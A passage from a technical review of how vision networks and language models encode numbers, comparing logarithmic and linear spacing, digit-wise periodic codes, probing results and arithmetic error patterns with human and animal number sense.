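Wang and Varma also arranged the numbers on a single line by similarity, and this line came to resemble the human number line as training progressed. They used the circles with equal total area, one of the two sets with the weakest size effect, so the line may resemble the human one more in the order of the numbers than in their compression. The similarity measure also gives every unit equal weight. *Reassessing Number-Detector Units in Convolutional Neural Networks* criticises equal weighting in a related method and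 proposes keeping only the units that matter for behaviour.

Wang and Varma could not repeat the experiment with *vision transformers*, which divide an image into patches and process them together. They found no saved versions from partway through training and lacked the computing power to train their own. Vision transformers came closer than convolutional networks to young children's performance on a test of geometry, but that test did not measure how these models space numbers.

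### Where the compression comes from

A network can become less precise for large numbers without seeing small numbers more often. Zhang and Wu trained their network on equally many pictures of each number, but when dot sizes varied more, its answers became less certain as the number grew. Even untrained networks have broader tuning for larger numbers. How often each number appears may still sharpen or reshape a network's number scale, but these simulations suggest that part of the pattern comes from adding up the contents of a picture.

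These experiments also suggest that a network's Weber fraction depends on the pictures as much as on the network. The "noise" is mostly variation between pictures with the same number of items. Greater variation in dot size therefore adds noise, which is why increasing it by 50% reduced accuracy from 95.6% to 64.2% in Zhang and Wu's experiment. Comparing a network's Weber fraction with a person's is meaningful only if both are tested on the same displays, as in the experiment by Testolin and colleagues.

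These results don't establish that the networks space numbers logarithmically, because noise that increases with number could produce the same imprecision. To settle the question, researchers would need to measure each number's average internal position separately from the scatter around it.

Kondapaneni and Perona (2021), in *A Number Sense as an Emergent Property of the Manipulating Brain*, found a nearly linear scale for number in a vision network. The network saw pictures of a scene before and after someone added an object, removed one or shuffled the objects around. It learned to tell which of these had happened, with no more than three objects in a scene and no information about their number. They then showed it scenes with up to 30 objects. Its internal responses fell along a line in almost perfect order of number, and their positions on that line formed the nearly linear scale.

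With the distance from zero objects to one as the unit, positions on the line closely matched the true number but fell slightly short of it, more so for larger numbers. Positions also varied more for larger numbers. In experiments that Kondapaneni and Perona cite, people's estimates of 20 to 400 objects show a similar mild compression, growing approximately as n^0.83, where n is the true number.

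The training task probably explains the even spacing. Adding an object always changes the number by one, so a network can recognise the action most easily if consecutive numbers are equally far apart on its scale. Dehaene and colleagues had suggested that experience with addition and subtraction teaches children to space numbers evenly, and this network seems to have learned something similar from adding and removing objects. If so, the spacing in a vision network depends on how its task uses number, and learning to see does not inevitably produce logarithmic compression.

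## Spacing of numbers inside language models

Unlike vision networks, language models learn about number mostly from text, and most published measurements find that their number scales are compressed. But these measurements mostly use written numerals rather than pictures of dots. Larger numbers have more digits, so what looks like a scale of magnitude may partly reflect the number of digits.

### Measuring the spacing

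Most of the studies follow roughly the same steps:

1. Insert many different numbers, one at a time, into the same short sentence or pattern, and run the model on each version.
2. Save the hidden state at one layer, usually at the number's last token or just after it.
3. Average the hidden states for each number over several sentences, so that the wording matters less.
4. Either reduce each hidden state to a position on a single line, or calculate the distance between every pair of numbers.
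5. Check whether a linear, power or logarithmic scale best predicts those positions or distances.

Researchers often use *principal component analysis* to place hidden states on a line. It finds the direction along which the hidden states differ most, called the *main axis*. The method does not use the numbers' values, so if the numbers fall in order along this axis, magnitude probably accounts for much of the difference between the hidden states.

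The three scales predict different spacings for 1, 10, 100 and 1,000. On a logarithmic scale, the three gaps are equal. On a square-root scale, the last gap is 10 times the first, and on a linear scale it is 100 times the first.

These methods measure spacing only, because averaging removes the scatter between sentences.

### Equal steps for each power of ten

AlQuabeh, Bojkovic and colleagues (2025), in *Number Representations in LLMs*, measured the positions of numbers along a line in six language models with up to 8 billion parameters (the values adjusted during training). Each prompt contained three random numbers set equal to themselves, such as "37=37", followed by the test number and an equals sign. They saved the hidden state at the final equals sign and kept only the numbers that the model then copied correctly.

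The test numbers came from groups around powers of ten (1 to 20, 81 to 120, 981 to 1,020 and so on). AlQuabeh and colleagues averaged the positions in each group and calculated a growth index, the ratio of each step between groups to the step before it. On a power scale n^b, the groups lie at about 10^b, 100^b and 1,000^b, so each step is 10^b times the last, and the compression exponent b is the base-10 logarithm of the growth index. The index is 1 for a logarithmic scale (b = 0) and 10 for a linear one (b = 1).

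They repeated the analysis with *partial least squares*, which finds the direction that varies most closely with a chosen target, here the numbers themselves. The table gives both sets of results as compression exponents.

| Model | Main axis | Axis fitted to the numbers |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-2-7B | −0.08 | 0.42 |
| Pythia-2.8B | −0.27 | 0.67 |
| GPT-2 Large | −0.24 | 0.06 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.02 | 1.17 |
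| LLaMA-3.1-8B | 0.06 | 0.30 |
| LLaMA-3.2-1B | 0.12 | 0.29 |

On the main axis, every model's spacing is close to logarithmic or even more compressed. The highest index was only 1.33, far from 10, although AlQuabeh and colleagues describe the models with the highest indices as approaching linear spacing. The value for LLaMA-3.1-8B means little because its numbers were poorly ordered along the main axis (a rank correlation of 0.41, compared with at least 0.93 for the other models).

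The fitted axis gives different results. Its exponents indicate spacing that ranges from nearly logarithmic in GPT-2 Large to slightly beyond linear in Mistral-7B, although the Mistral estimate is very uncertain. The results may differ partly because the two methods used different layers of each model.

AlQuabeh and colleagues trust the main axis more than the fitted one, because fitting an axis to the numbers favours directions with even spacing. This is a good reason not to take the fitted axis as representative of the overall layout, but it is still a real direction in the hidden states, and a later layer could use it as easily as the main one. If a model stored both n and ln(n), in different directions, researchers could find a linear or a logarithmic scale depending on where they looked. The spacing along the main axis accounts for the most variation, but the model may rely on another.

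Awad and colleagues also measured compression along a main axis, so the same uncertainty applies to the link they reported between training text and compression.

### Magnitude or number of digits?

A more serious problem is that, with these test numbers, a model would appear to have a logarithmic scale even if its hidden states recorded only how many digits a number has. The group from 1 to 20 averages 1.55 digits, and the groups around 100, 1,000 and 10,000 average 2.53, 3.53 and 4.53. The steps are almost equal, so the growth index would be about 1.

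AlQuabeh and colleagues controlled for length with strings of random letters that had the same token counts as the numbers. The letter strings had a growth index below 1 in five of the six models. In four models the strings were not clearly ordered by length, so their indices are hard to interpret. But in Pythia-2.8B they were well ordered, and their index was 0.53, almost the same as the 0.54 for numbers. Length alone can therefore produce this kind of compression.

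The control also found that the main axis explained 31–60% of the variation between numbers but only 16–24% between letter strings. AlQuabeh and colleagues take this as evidence that numbers form a line in a way that letters do not. They may be right, but these percentages measure how closely the hidden states fit a line, not how they are spaced along it.

Testing every number in a range better separates a number's magnitude from its length, because most neighbouring numbers then have the same number of digits. Fu and colleagues did this with the numbers 1 to 100 in the language-model parts of seven vision-language models. In the four models with the clearest number lines, a logarithmic scale explained 95% of the variation in position along the main axis, compared with 73% for a linear scale.

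Digit count can't account for this result, because a logarithmic fit could explain at most 58% of the variation if positions depended only on the number of digits. The result also rules out weak compression. On a perfect square-root scale, the logarithmic fit would explain 93% of the variation and the linear fit 96%, compared with 100% and 80% on a perfect logarithmic scale. These four models therefore seem to space numbers almost logarithmically, even among numbers of the same length.

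The other three models had less orderly number lines, and the logarithmic fit explained only 43% of the variation on average. The linear fit was better in one of them, CLIP, but explained just 37%.

### Comparing every pair of numbers

Cacioli compared distances between hidden states, which avoids choosing a single axis. The 26 test numbers were 1 to 10, 15, the multiples of ten from 20 to 90, and seven numbers from 100 to 1,000. Cacioli put each number in five sentences, averaged its hidden states over them, and calculated the distances between all 325 pairs of numbers. The two main models were the instruction-trained versions of Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B.

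The analysis ranks the pairs from closest to furthest apart and compares this ranking with the one each scale predicts. In Llama's best layers, the rank correlation was 0.93 to 0.96 for a logarithmic scale and 0.51 to 0.69 for a linear one. In a fit to the distances themselves, the logarithmic scale explained 83–88% of their variation and the linear scale 14–32%.

Using ranks addresses the objection that numbers evenly spaced along a curved path could look compressed, because straight-line distances would understate the largest gaps. If the path curved regularly, larger gaps could still give larger distances. The linear scale would then predict the ranking perfectly, which it did not.

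The logarithmic scale fit better than the linear one in all 16 of the later layers in both models, whether Cacioli measured the angle or the straight-line distance between hidden states. The version of Llama without instruction training had almost the same spacing, so the spacing seems to come from the initial training on text. In a third model, Qwen-2.5-7B, the logarithmic scale also fit better at every layer tested. But it explained at most 54% of the variation in distance, except in the final layer, where Cacioli considers the higher value a likely artefact. A logarithmic scale can therefore fit consistently better than a linear one without describing a model's number code well.

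The compression exponent mentioned earlier was about 0.01 in every model. A lower limit of 0.01 in the fitting procedure would explain this close agreement, which would be surprising if the fits were unconstrained. In that case, some models could compress numbers more than a logarithm does, as three of the models in AlQuabeh and colleagues' experiment appear to.

The models' compression isn't unusual compared with the tuning of monkeys' number neurons, which is also roughly symmetric on a logarithmic axis. Cacioli argues that it exceeds the compression of any human sense, because human exponents range from about 0.33 for brightness to 3.5 for electric shock. But those exponents come from people's ratings, which may distort the underlying scale. The models' exponent describes distances between internal states, so the neurons are a closer biological equivalent.

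Cacioli found compressed spacing for durations and distances too, using 19 durations from one second to one year and 14 distances from one metre to 1,000 kilometres. A logarithmic scale again fitted better than a linear one at every later layer. But this is weak evidence for a logarithmic scale when the values span such a wide range. On a linear scale, every duration up to an hour would fall within about the first ten-thousandth of the line. For durations in Llama, a power scale fitted better than a logarithmic one in 9 of the 16 layers.

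Units are a further problem, because short durations appeared in seconds and long ones in hours or days. Cacioli found that hidden states for the same quantity in different units, such as 120 seconds and 2 minutes, were less similar than those for different quantities in the same unit. The apparent scale may therefore largely reflect which unit appears in the text. Cacioli had planned to repeat the test with a single unit if this happened, but did not do so.

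### What the controls rule out

Several of Cacioli's controls ask whether the spacing of numbers could come from something other than magnitude:

- **Digit count:** After allowing for digit count, differences in log magnitude explained 55–63% of the remaining variation in distance. After allowing for log magnitude, digit count explained 8–15%.
- **Tokens:** Restricting the analysis to numbers that Llama receives as single tokens hardly changed the fit. Almost all of the numbers were single tokens already, so Llama's compressed spacing can't come from counting tokens.
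- **Word frequency:** Nouns chosen to match the numbers' frequencies did not show the same structure, as described earlier.
- **Sentence wording:** Distances depended on which number appeared and hardly at all on the sentence around it.

The digit-count control is the most important, but the choice of numbers makes it difficult because digit count explains 86% of the variation in the logarithms of the 26 numbers. A statistical correction can still separate digit count from log magnitude, but it has to rely on the remaining 14%. Cacioli also planned to test number words such as "forty-seven", whose length grows much less regularly with magnitude, but did not do so.

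### Jumps at 10 and 100

A more direct test is to check whether the spacing changes when a number gains a digit. On a smooth logarithmic scale, 99 and 100 are about as close together as 100 and 101. Cacioli (2026), in *Categorical Perception in Large Language Model Hidden States*, tested this in six models, using every number from 4 to 20 and 13 numbers from 70 to 130.

The step from 9 to 10 was 1.4 to 2.3 times the average step between other neighbouring numbers. On a smooth logarithmic scale, it would be almost exactly average for this range. Cacioli found no such jump near 15, where the number of digits stays the same.

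The effect was much larger at 100. For numbers between 70 and 130, the smooth logarithmic scale's best correlation with the ranking of distances was only 0.14 to 0.44, depending on the model. Adding a fixed jump between two-digit and three-digit numbers raised this to between 0.32 and 0.68. The jump matters more here because the numbers are closer together on a logarithmic scale. 130 is less than twice 70, whereas 20 is five times 4.

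Tokens are only part of the explanation. Llama receives both 9 and 10 as single tokens, yet it has a jump between them. It may have learned that one-digit and two-digit numbers appear in different contexts, or how the numbers are spelled.

These models therefore seem to have a compressed scale with a break wherever numbers gain a digit. Over a range such as 1 to 1,000, the breaks help make the scale look logarithmic because they are evenly spaced on a logarithmic axis. Within a narrow range, they can hide the smooth part of the scale.

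A model could produce this layout without a single scale of magnitude. A number's digit count and first digit give a rough value for its logarithm, so a model that stored these two facts separately would place numbers at approximately logarithmic distances. Cacioli acknowledges that distances don't reveal how a model encodes numbers, and that any smooth compression would give similar correlations.

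*What is a Number, That a Large Language Model May Know It?* (2025) reports that models mix numerical distance with *edit distance*, the number of characters that must change to turn one string into another. By edit distance, 199 is closer to 999 than to 200. Giving the model more context reduced this mixing but did not remove it.

### Why linear probes can read a logarithmic scale

In *Language Models Encode the Value of Numbers Linearly*, Zhu, Dai and Sui (2024) gave LLaMA-2 and Mistral models addition problems with numbers of 2 to 10 digits, and trained linear probes to read the numbers from the hidden states. The probes' outputs correlated strongly with the correct values at every layer, which seems at first to contradict the evidence for logarithmic spacing.

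The two findings only appear to contradict each other, because "linear" has two meanings. A linear probe multiplies each entry of a hidden state by a weight and adds up the results, and it can be trained to output any quantity. Zhu and colleagues trained theirs to output the base-2 logarithm of each number, because the numbers covered a wide range. Their success shows that a weighted sum can recover a number's *logarithm*, as one would expect from a logarithmic scale. Cacioli instead describes their study as evidence for linear spacing, and reconciles the two findings by noting, correctly, that a logarithmic curve is nearly straight over short ranges.

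High correlations are also easy to achieve in this experiment. The numbers were spread evenly over nine lengths, so a probe using only digit count could explain about 99% of the variation in their logarithms. In the first layer of LLaMA-2-7B, the probe does produce similar values for numbers of the same length.

Better evidence suggests that later layers contain more than a number's length. By layer 10, the probes' outputs closely followed the true values. The probes also recovered the numbers in the problem better than they recovered random numbers of the same length that were not in it. But at every layer, fewer than half of the outputs were within 1% of the correct number. A linear probe therefore recovers approximate magnitude, which would not be enough for exact addition.

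*LLMs Know More About Numbers than They Can Say* (Yuchi, Du and Eisner, 2026) extended the test to numbers in scientific notation, such as 5.7 × 10², where magnitude doesn't depend on the numeral's length as it does in ordinary notation. In Mistral-7B, a probe trained on both formats recovered magnitude with a median error of about 2.3%. However, a probe trained on one format worked much less well on the other, so the model may store magnitude differently for each format.

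The error rose to 19% when Yuchi and colleagues used numbers from scientific papers. They suggest that the accuracy on the simpler text depended on its very restricted wording. When they compared pairs of numbers using the magnitudes that the probes recovered, the results were no better than chance for numbers that differed by less than about 15%. But another kind of probe, trained to identify the larger number, often did better on close pairs, so the limit is partly due to the method.

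A model's hidden states could contain a precise repeating code for numbers alongside a rough logarithmic scale of magnitude. *Pre-trained Language Models Learn Remarkably Accurate Representations of Numbers* (2025) reports that probes based on repeating waves recovered the numbers 0 to 999 from models' input layers better than ordinary linear regression did.

### A count without numerals

*When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen et al., 2026) examines how a language model tracks the number of characters in the current line. The model needs this count to predict the next token in documents that start a new line after a fixed number of characters. This task is closer to numerosity than most tests of language models are, because the count never appears as a numeral and the model must work it out from the text.

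In Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku, a linear probe recovered the character count itself, not its logarithm, with an R² of 0.985. When Gurnee and colleagues averaged the hidden states for each count from 1 to 150, they found a twisting curve that needed six dimensions to describe well, rather than an evenly spaced line. They also found ten internal *features*, patterns of activity that each respond to a particular range of counts. The ranges were wider for larger counts, much as number neurons in monkeys have wider tuning curves for larger numbers.

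This is good evidence that a language model can become less precise as quantities grow, even when digit count has no effect. It also shows that a successful linear probe reveals little about spacing, because a weighted sum can recover evenly spaced values from a curved path whose neighbouring points become harder to distinguish as the count grows.

The curve may help the model keep neighbouring counts apart. Gurnee and colleagues point out that spacing 150 positions evenly along a straight line would require either very large values at one end or very small gaps between neighbours. A path that bends through several dimensions can avoid both problems. A brain-like loss of precision could then result from fitting many counts into limited space rather than from how often each count occurs.

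Apart from Haiku, most of the models in this research have 9 billion parameters or fewer and are much less capable than the leading models of 2026. Companies rarely allow outside researchers to inspect the hidden states of their largest models, so nobody has shown whether those models space numerals in the same way.

### Spacing changes with the task

A person can think of 7 as a quantity, as the number after 6, or as an odd number. In *The Representational Geometry of Number*, Hu, Niu and Varma (2026) tested whether a model's number scale also depends on context. They placed the numbers 1 to 9 in sentences about quantity, comparison, arithmetic and order, and compared the hidden states in BERT, GPT-2 and two Qwen models. These numbers all have one digit, so digit count can't explain the spacing between them.

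The relative positions of the numbers were very similar from one task to another. After the researchers rotated, shifted and resized the layouts to match, the average mismatch was about 0.01, compared with 0.08 to 0.27 when they shuffled the numbers. But the layouts for different tasks mostly lay in different directions, so an axis that captures magnitude in sentences about arithmetic may miss much of it in sentences about quantity.

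The size effect, the main evidence for compression here, varied more. In BERT, it appeared in every task that Hu and colleagues tested for it. In Qwen2.5-Math, a model with extra training on mathematics, it appeared with sentences requiring a larger number or the next number, but not with those requiring a smaller number or the previous one. All of these tasks use the same nine numbers, so how often each number occurs in the training text cannot explain the difference. A compression exponent measured with one kind of sentence may therefore not apply to the same model with other kinds.

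Numbers in ordinary text produce a less orderly scale. For *Geometry of Ordinal Representations in Language Models*, Bassi and Tomar (2026) collected numbers from web pages and grouped them by power of ten, from single digits to hundreds of millions. In two Gemma models and Qwen3-4B, the average hidden states for these groups did not fall in a clear order along the main axes and took four or five dimensions to describe. Linear probes could still partly recover the power of ten, with a best R² between 0.54 and 0.69.

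Some of the disorder may come from the sample, since very large numbers are rare on web pages and their averages are less reliable. But web pages also use numbers as dates, prices, scores and page numbers, and a model may need to treat these differently. The smooth number lines in other experiments come from short, repetitive sentences in which little changes except the number. Those experiments show that a model can arrange numbers on a compressed scale, but the results from web text suggest that a number's position often depends on more than its magnitude.

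## Digit and periodic codes inside language models

A compressed scale can represent a number's approximate size, but it doesn't explain how language models often get every digit of a sum right. These models also contain codes that repeat at regular intervals, such as one that groups 7, 17 and 27 together. These codes have no counterpart in the approximate number system, because a last digit is a property of a written number, not of a set of dots.

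### A circle for each digit

Levy and Geva (2025), in *Language Models Encode Numbers Using Digit Representations in Base 10*, trained probes to read each decimal digit separately. Each probe mapped a hidden state to a point on a circle, where the digits 0 to 9 are evenly spaced and 9 is next to 0. They trained the probes on 1,800 numbers and tested them on 200 others.

The probes got every decimal digit right for 91% of the new numbers in Llama-3-8B and 92% in Mistral-7B, averaged over all but the earliest layers. When Levy and Geva tried other number bases, base 5 reached 67% and 72%, and no other base exceeded 16%. The result is surprising for Llama because it receives every number up to 999 as a single token. The tokens for 375 and 325 don't show that the numbers share two digits, so the model must have learned this from the text around them.

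Reading the whole number from a single circle almost never worked, but this required separating 2,000 positions only 0.18° apart, whereas digits are 36° apart. The wave-based probes in *Pre-trained Language Models Learn Remarkably Accurate Representations of Numbers*, which combine many periods, recovered the exact number almost every time in models with up to 72 billion parameters. *Probing for Arithmetic Errors in Language Models* (2025) also found digits arranged in a circle inside a model adding three-digit numbers, and the circle was clearer in deeper layers.

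To test whether Llama uses these circles, Levy and Geva gave it problems such as "375 + 0 =" and moved the hidden state for 375 to the opposite side of one digit's circle. On the tens circle, this should turn the 7 into a 2, so that the model answers 325. The model gave exactly the intended answer in 10–15% of cases and came close in about half. Changing the number with a linear probe gave the exact answer less than 1% of the time. The circles therefore affect the answer, but the low success rate suggests that the model also stores the number in another form, or had already copied it elsewhere.

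### Adding 47 and 38

A code with a period of 10 places each number at an angle of 36° times its value, so every ten numbers make a full turn. The number 47 lands at 252°, the same position as 7, and 38 lands at 288°, the same position as 8. The angles add up to 540°, a full turn plus 180°, which is the position for 5. The model can therefore find that the last digit of 47 + 38 is 5 without representing the size of either number. Any error below 18° leaves the answer unchanged, even for numbers in the millions.

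On a logarithmic scale, adding the positions of 47 and 38 gives the position of their product, 1,786. To get their sum, 85, a model would first have to undo the compression, and the result would still be approximate. Because 85 is only 1.2% larger than 84, an error of about 0.6% is enough to give the wrong answer. Even an observer with a Weber fraction of 0.02, far smaller than a person's, would correctly name 85 only 23% of the time.

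The two codes work well together. If the periodic code shows that the answer ends in 5, the same observer only has to use the scale to distinguish 85 from numbers such as 75 and 95, and would be right 99.7% of the time.

A model can also use components with periods of 2 and 5 to compute the last digit of a sum. An odd number plus an even number is odd, so 47 + 38 is odd. The two numbers leave remainders of 2 and 3 when divided by 5, and these add up to 5, so the sum is divisible by 5. Odd multiples of 5 always end in 5, so the last digit must be 5.

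Tianyi Zhou and colleagues (2024) showed that language models use periodic components in arithmetic, and that components with short and long periods play different roles. Subhash Kantamneni and Max Tegmark (2025) described a helix, which combines a circle with a line and so could hold both a repeating code and a number's size. *Language Models Learn Universal Representations of Numbers* (2026) reports that strengthening the periodic pattern inside models can reduce their arithmetic errors, which is further evidence that models use it.

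Cacioli found no sign of a periodic code alongside the logarithmic spacing in Llama and Mistral, but this is only weak evidence against one. Cacioli planned to test for periodic codes only if the smooth scales fit badly, and they did not, so the test was never run. In addition, 16 of the 26 test numbers ended in 0, and a code for the last digit would group all of those together.

### Periodic peaks and readable remainders

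*Convergent Evolution* examines where these codes come from. The researchers took the values a model first uses to represent each number from 0 to 999 and measured how strongly they repeat at each period. They found peaks at periods of 2, 5 and 10 in every language model they tested, and in older methods that represent each word by the words near it. The same peaks appeared in a count of how often each number occurs in text, presumably because writers favour round numbers.

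A peak does not guarantee that a probe can read the remainder after division by 2, 5 or 10. The researchers proved this with a code that gives each number a single position: five times its last digit, plus B times the number formed by the other digits. When B is 0.03, all the numbers ending in 7 lie between 35 and 38, and those ending in 8 start at 40, so a linear probe can separate them. When B is 31, the number 7 lies at 35, between 10 at 31 and 11 at 36. The last digits are then so mixed that the best linear probe hardly beats guessing, even though the repetition at period 10 is equally strong.

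The researchers then trained models of around 300 million parameters on the same 10 billion tokens of web text. They compared the Transformer, the design behind most current language models, with three *recurrent* designs, which read text in order and keep a running summary. Two of these, Mamba-2 and Gated DeltaNet, are recent, and the third, the LSTM, is older. The table shows how well linear probes read the last digit, where 0 is guessing and 100 is perfect. Paired scores come from two training algorithms.

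| Model or data | Score for the last digit |
|---|---|
| Transformer | 72 and 85 |
| Mamba-2 | 77 and 80 |
| Gated DeltaNet | 70 and 78 |
| LSTM with shortcuts between layers | 39 |
| word2vec (older word-based method) | 29 |
| PPMI (older word-based method) | 27 |
| LSTM | about 0 |
| Number frequencies alone | about 0 |

The LSTM had a stronger periodic signal than the Transformer, but its representations of numbers with the same last digit varied so much that the groups for different digits overlapped. The peaks in its signal closely resembled those in how often each number occurs, so the LSTM may have learned little about numbers except how common they are.

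Changing the training text had a similar effect. The Transformer's score fell from 85 to 77 when the model could connect at most eight numbers, and to 45 when it could use only one. It fell to 29 when the numbers came from other passages, and to about 0 with random numbers that kept only the original frequencies. The peaks hardly changed in any of these versions. Number frequencies alone can therefore produce an orderly pattern from which the last digit can't be read. Claims about logarithmic spacing need the same caution.

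Eight existing models, with 124 million to 671 billion parameters, all scored at least 98 on remainders after division by 2, 5 and 10. Division by 7 is a harder test because the remainder depends on the whole number, not just its last digit. Seven of the models scored close to 0 on it, but the largest, DeepSeek-V3, scored 84. Its code for each number must therefore contain precise information about more than the last digit.

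Models can also learn remainders from arithmetic alone. The researchers trained Transformers only on addition and split long numbers into tokens of up to three digits. The final token of a sum was then its remainder after division by 1,000, so the models had to learn remainders, and probes read the last digit almost perfectly. When each number and each sum fitted in one token, the probes did no better than chance. Models trained in base 15 learned remainders after division by 3, 5 and 15 instead of 2, 5 and 10. This supports the view that these codes come from written notation, unlike the compressed tuning of number neurons in animals that have never learned to write.

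### Place value in models and people

The jumps at 10 and 100 show that written notation also affects a model's scale of magnitude. After accounting for logarithmic distance, Cacioli found that whether two numbers fell on opposite sides of the boundary at 10 explained a further 5–27% of the variation in distance on average, depending on the model. Cacioli found no similar jump between temperatures that people call cold and those they call hot, so two verbal categories aren't enough to produce one.

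Cacioli also gave the models 17 invented words, such as "blicket", and told them the order. The hidden states followed this order, but in most models the jump at the position corresponding to 10 was much smaller. Order alone therefore explains little of the jump, which is probably due mostly to the written form of the numbers.

The jump also affected comparisons. Four of the models chose the larger number at least 99.9% of the time, but they favoured their answer more strongly when one number was below 10 and the other was 10 or more, even at the same logarithmic distance.

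People also depart from a smooth scale when they read numerals. Hinrichs, Yurko and Hu (1981) found jumps in response times at the boundaries between decades, such as 59 to 60. This fits the delay for same-decade numerals in Dehaene's experiments. The closest parallel in models is the models' weaker preference when both numbers have the same number of digits. But Cacioli did not test for a jump between numbers such as 59 and 60, which have different tens digits but the same number of digits.

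Nuerk, Weger and Willmes (2001) identified another human departure from logarithmic compression, the *unit-decade compatibility effect*. People tend to compare 42 with 57 faster than 47 with 62, although both pairs are 15 apart and have similar ratios. Both digits of 57 are larger than the corresponding digits of 42, but 62 has a smaller units digit than 47. This mismatch seems to slow people down even though the tens digits are enough to determine which number is larger. People must therefore process the digits at least partly separately, as a model with a code for each digit could.

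Levy and Geva's comparison test could not reveal a compatibility effect, because the two numbers in each pair differed in only one digit. However, Llama was least accurate when the hundreds differed, which a smooth scale cannot explain. It chose the larger number 94% of the time when the units differed, 97% when the tens differed and 92% when the hundreds differed. An observer with a logarithmic scale and a Weber fraction of 0.2 would be right about 99% of the time when comparing 300 with 600, but only 51% of the time when comparing 500 with 504.

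### Numbers as strings

A model can also treat a numeral as a string of characters, as people do with phone numbers. In *What is a Number, That a Large Language Model May Know It?*, Marjieh, Veselovsky and colleagues asked six models to rate the similarity of every pair of numbers from 0 to 999. They tried to predict the ratings from edit distance and from a numerical distance that depends on the numbers' ratio.

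On average, numerical distance alone explained 61% of the variation in the ratings, edit distance alone 21%, and the two together 73%. Replacing the ratio-based distance with the plain difference between the numbers reduced the combined figure to 57%, so the ratings suggest compression. Labelling the numbers as integers weakened the link with edit distance, and labelling them as strings strengthened it. When the prompt presented numbers in base 4, an unfamiliar notation, edit distance predicted the ratings of Llama-3.1-70B and GPT-4o better than numerical distance did.

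Confusing shared digits with numerical closeness can affect practical choices. Marjieh and colleagues gave models a target concentration, such as 785 parts per million, and offered two test tubes, such as 685 and 791. The correct choice is 791, but 685 shares more digits with the target. Llama-3.1-8B chose the wrong tube 37% of the time with three-digit numbers and 47% with five-digit ones. GPT-4o chose the wrong tube less than 0.5% of the time in both cases, so a model can mix the two kinds of similarity in its ratings and still choose correctly.

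*Embedding models*, which turn text into lists of numbers for tasks such as search, may have the same weakness. According to *Embedding Models Measure in Peculiar Ways* (2026), similarity between numbers followed their written form more closely than their numerical distance in 19 of 24 such models. But the paper measured distance as the plain difference between numbers, which would understate how closely similarity follows magnitude if the models compress it.

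### The errors each code predicts

Suppose a model is adding 132, 238, 324 and 139, which sum to 833. If it relies on a noisy scale, its wrong answers should mostly be close to 833, such as 831 or 834, and the typical error should grow with the size of the sum. If it stores each digit separately, it should sometimes get a single digit wrong and answer 633 or 823.

Levy and Geva tested this by giving Llama-3-8B 5,000 additions of seven numbers, with sums below 1,000. Most errors were multiples of 10 or 100. If errors were spread smoothly around the right answer, only about a tenth would be. With four to eight numbers to add, about 80% of wrong answers had a single wrong digit, often not the last one. GPT-4o showed a similar pattern when adding 20 numbers.

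Errors in multiples of 10 are strong evidence against a compressed scale working alone, but they don't rule out a compressed scale combined with a periodic code. A model that computed the last digit exactly and estimated the rest would also make these errors. Researchers could test for this combination by checking whether errors of 10 or 20 become more common as sums grow, since noise on a compressed scale should have this effect.

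Longer sums produce other errors that have little to do with magnitude. Bie, Dick and colleagues (2026), in *AI-rithmetic*, asked several models to add two numbers of up to 100 digits and write only the answer. Two kinds of mistake explained 88% of errors in Claude Opus 4.1, 63% in GPT-5 and 92% in Gemini 2.5 Pro, all models from 2025:

- **Misalignment:** The model adds the numbers as if one had shifted sideways. For 555,555 + 123,456, a shift of one place gives 5,679,006 instead of 679,011.
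- **Close carries:** The model carries a 1 when a column adds up to 9, or fails to carry when it adds up to 10.

A misaligned answer can be about ten times too large, which would be an extraordinary error for an estimator. Misalignment also depends on how numbers are split into tokens. GPT-5 splits long numbers into groups of three digits, and it was more accurate when the number of digits was a multiple of three. Errors on close carries were roughly independent, so if each carry goes wrong with probability p, a sum with n of them comes out right with probability (1 − p)^n. Longer numbers are therefore harder because there are more chances for error, not because the model represents large numbers less precisely.

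*The Shape of Addition* (2026) found evidence that most of a model's errors in adding three numbers came from the carry. Even when the model wrote a wrong digit, a probe could usually read the correct column total, before any carry, from its hidden states. The errors clustered near the boundary where the carry changes.

That clustering suggests one way approximate magnitude could still matter. A model writes the leftmost digits first, so it has to judge whether the columns to the right will produce a carry before it writes them. If that judgement is approximate, column totals of 9 and 10 will be the easiest to confuse. The resulting error could be 10 or 10 million, depending on the column, so a small misjudgement would not produce the proportional errors that Weber's law predicts.

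## Noise and causal use inside language models

Compressed spacing leads to mistakes only if noise blurs a number's position on the scale and the model uses that position to answer. Researchers have looked for both the noise and this use of position inside language models, but the results are less clear than those for spacing.

### How scatter changes with number

In *Same Geometry, Opposite Noise*, Cacioli reused the hidden states from the study of spacing. For each of the 26 numbers, Cacioli measured how widely the hidden states from the five sentences scattered around their average, then fitted an exponent for how the scatter changed as numbers grew. A negative exponent means that larger numbers have less scatter. The table gives averages over the 16 later layers.

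| Model | All directions | All directions, minus shifts common to a sentence | Along the main number axis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B, instruction-trained | −0.046 | −0.009 | −0.189 |
| Mistral-7B, instruction-trained | −0.042 | −0.007 | −0.210 |
| Llama-3-8B, base version | −0.031 | −0.005 | −0.085 |

Even small exponents matter here because the numbers cover a thousandfold range. At −0.046, the scatter is 27% smaller for 1,000 than for 1, and at −0.189 it is 73% smaller. After removing shifts that a sentence causes equally in every number (middle column), the scatter is practically constant.

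The exponents of −0.17 to −0.42 mentioned earlier come from a follow-up analysis in the same paper, and they are exactly twice the values for the main number axis. The follow-up probably used the variance, whose exponent is always twice that of the standard deviation. If so, the efficient-coding prediction that allowed for this scatter becomes a compression exponent of 0.02 to 0.14 instead of −0.19 to 0.06, and the measured 0.01 falls just outside the new range.

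### The benchmark for a logarithmic scale

Cacioli concludes that the models' noise is the opposite of biological noise, because scalar variability would give an exponent of 1 and every measured exponent was negative. But 1 is the right benchmark only for a linear scale. On a logarithmic scale, constant internal noise produces Weber's law, so the benchmark should be 0.

An exponent of −0.189 on a logarithmic scale means that the spread grows as about n^0.81 in number units. The spread grows as n^0.79 for Mistral and n^0.92 for the base version of Llama. In some of the experiments described earlier, the spread of people's estimates grew with similar exponents, from 0.71 to about 0.85. An observer with an exponent of 0.81 who scored 74% when comparing 10 with 12 would score 80% when comparing 40 with 48. Under Weber's law, the score would stay at 74%.

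With an exponent of 1, the spread would instead grow as n², so someone whose estimates of 10 were typically off by 1 would typically be off by 100 when estimating 100. Number neurons in monkeys have tuning curves of roughly constant width on a logarithmic axis, so the nearest biological parallel also has an exponent near 0. The models' scatter is therefore compatible with Weber's law. No biological noise is missing, so there is no need for Cacioli's proposed explanation that the models lack metabolic limits.

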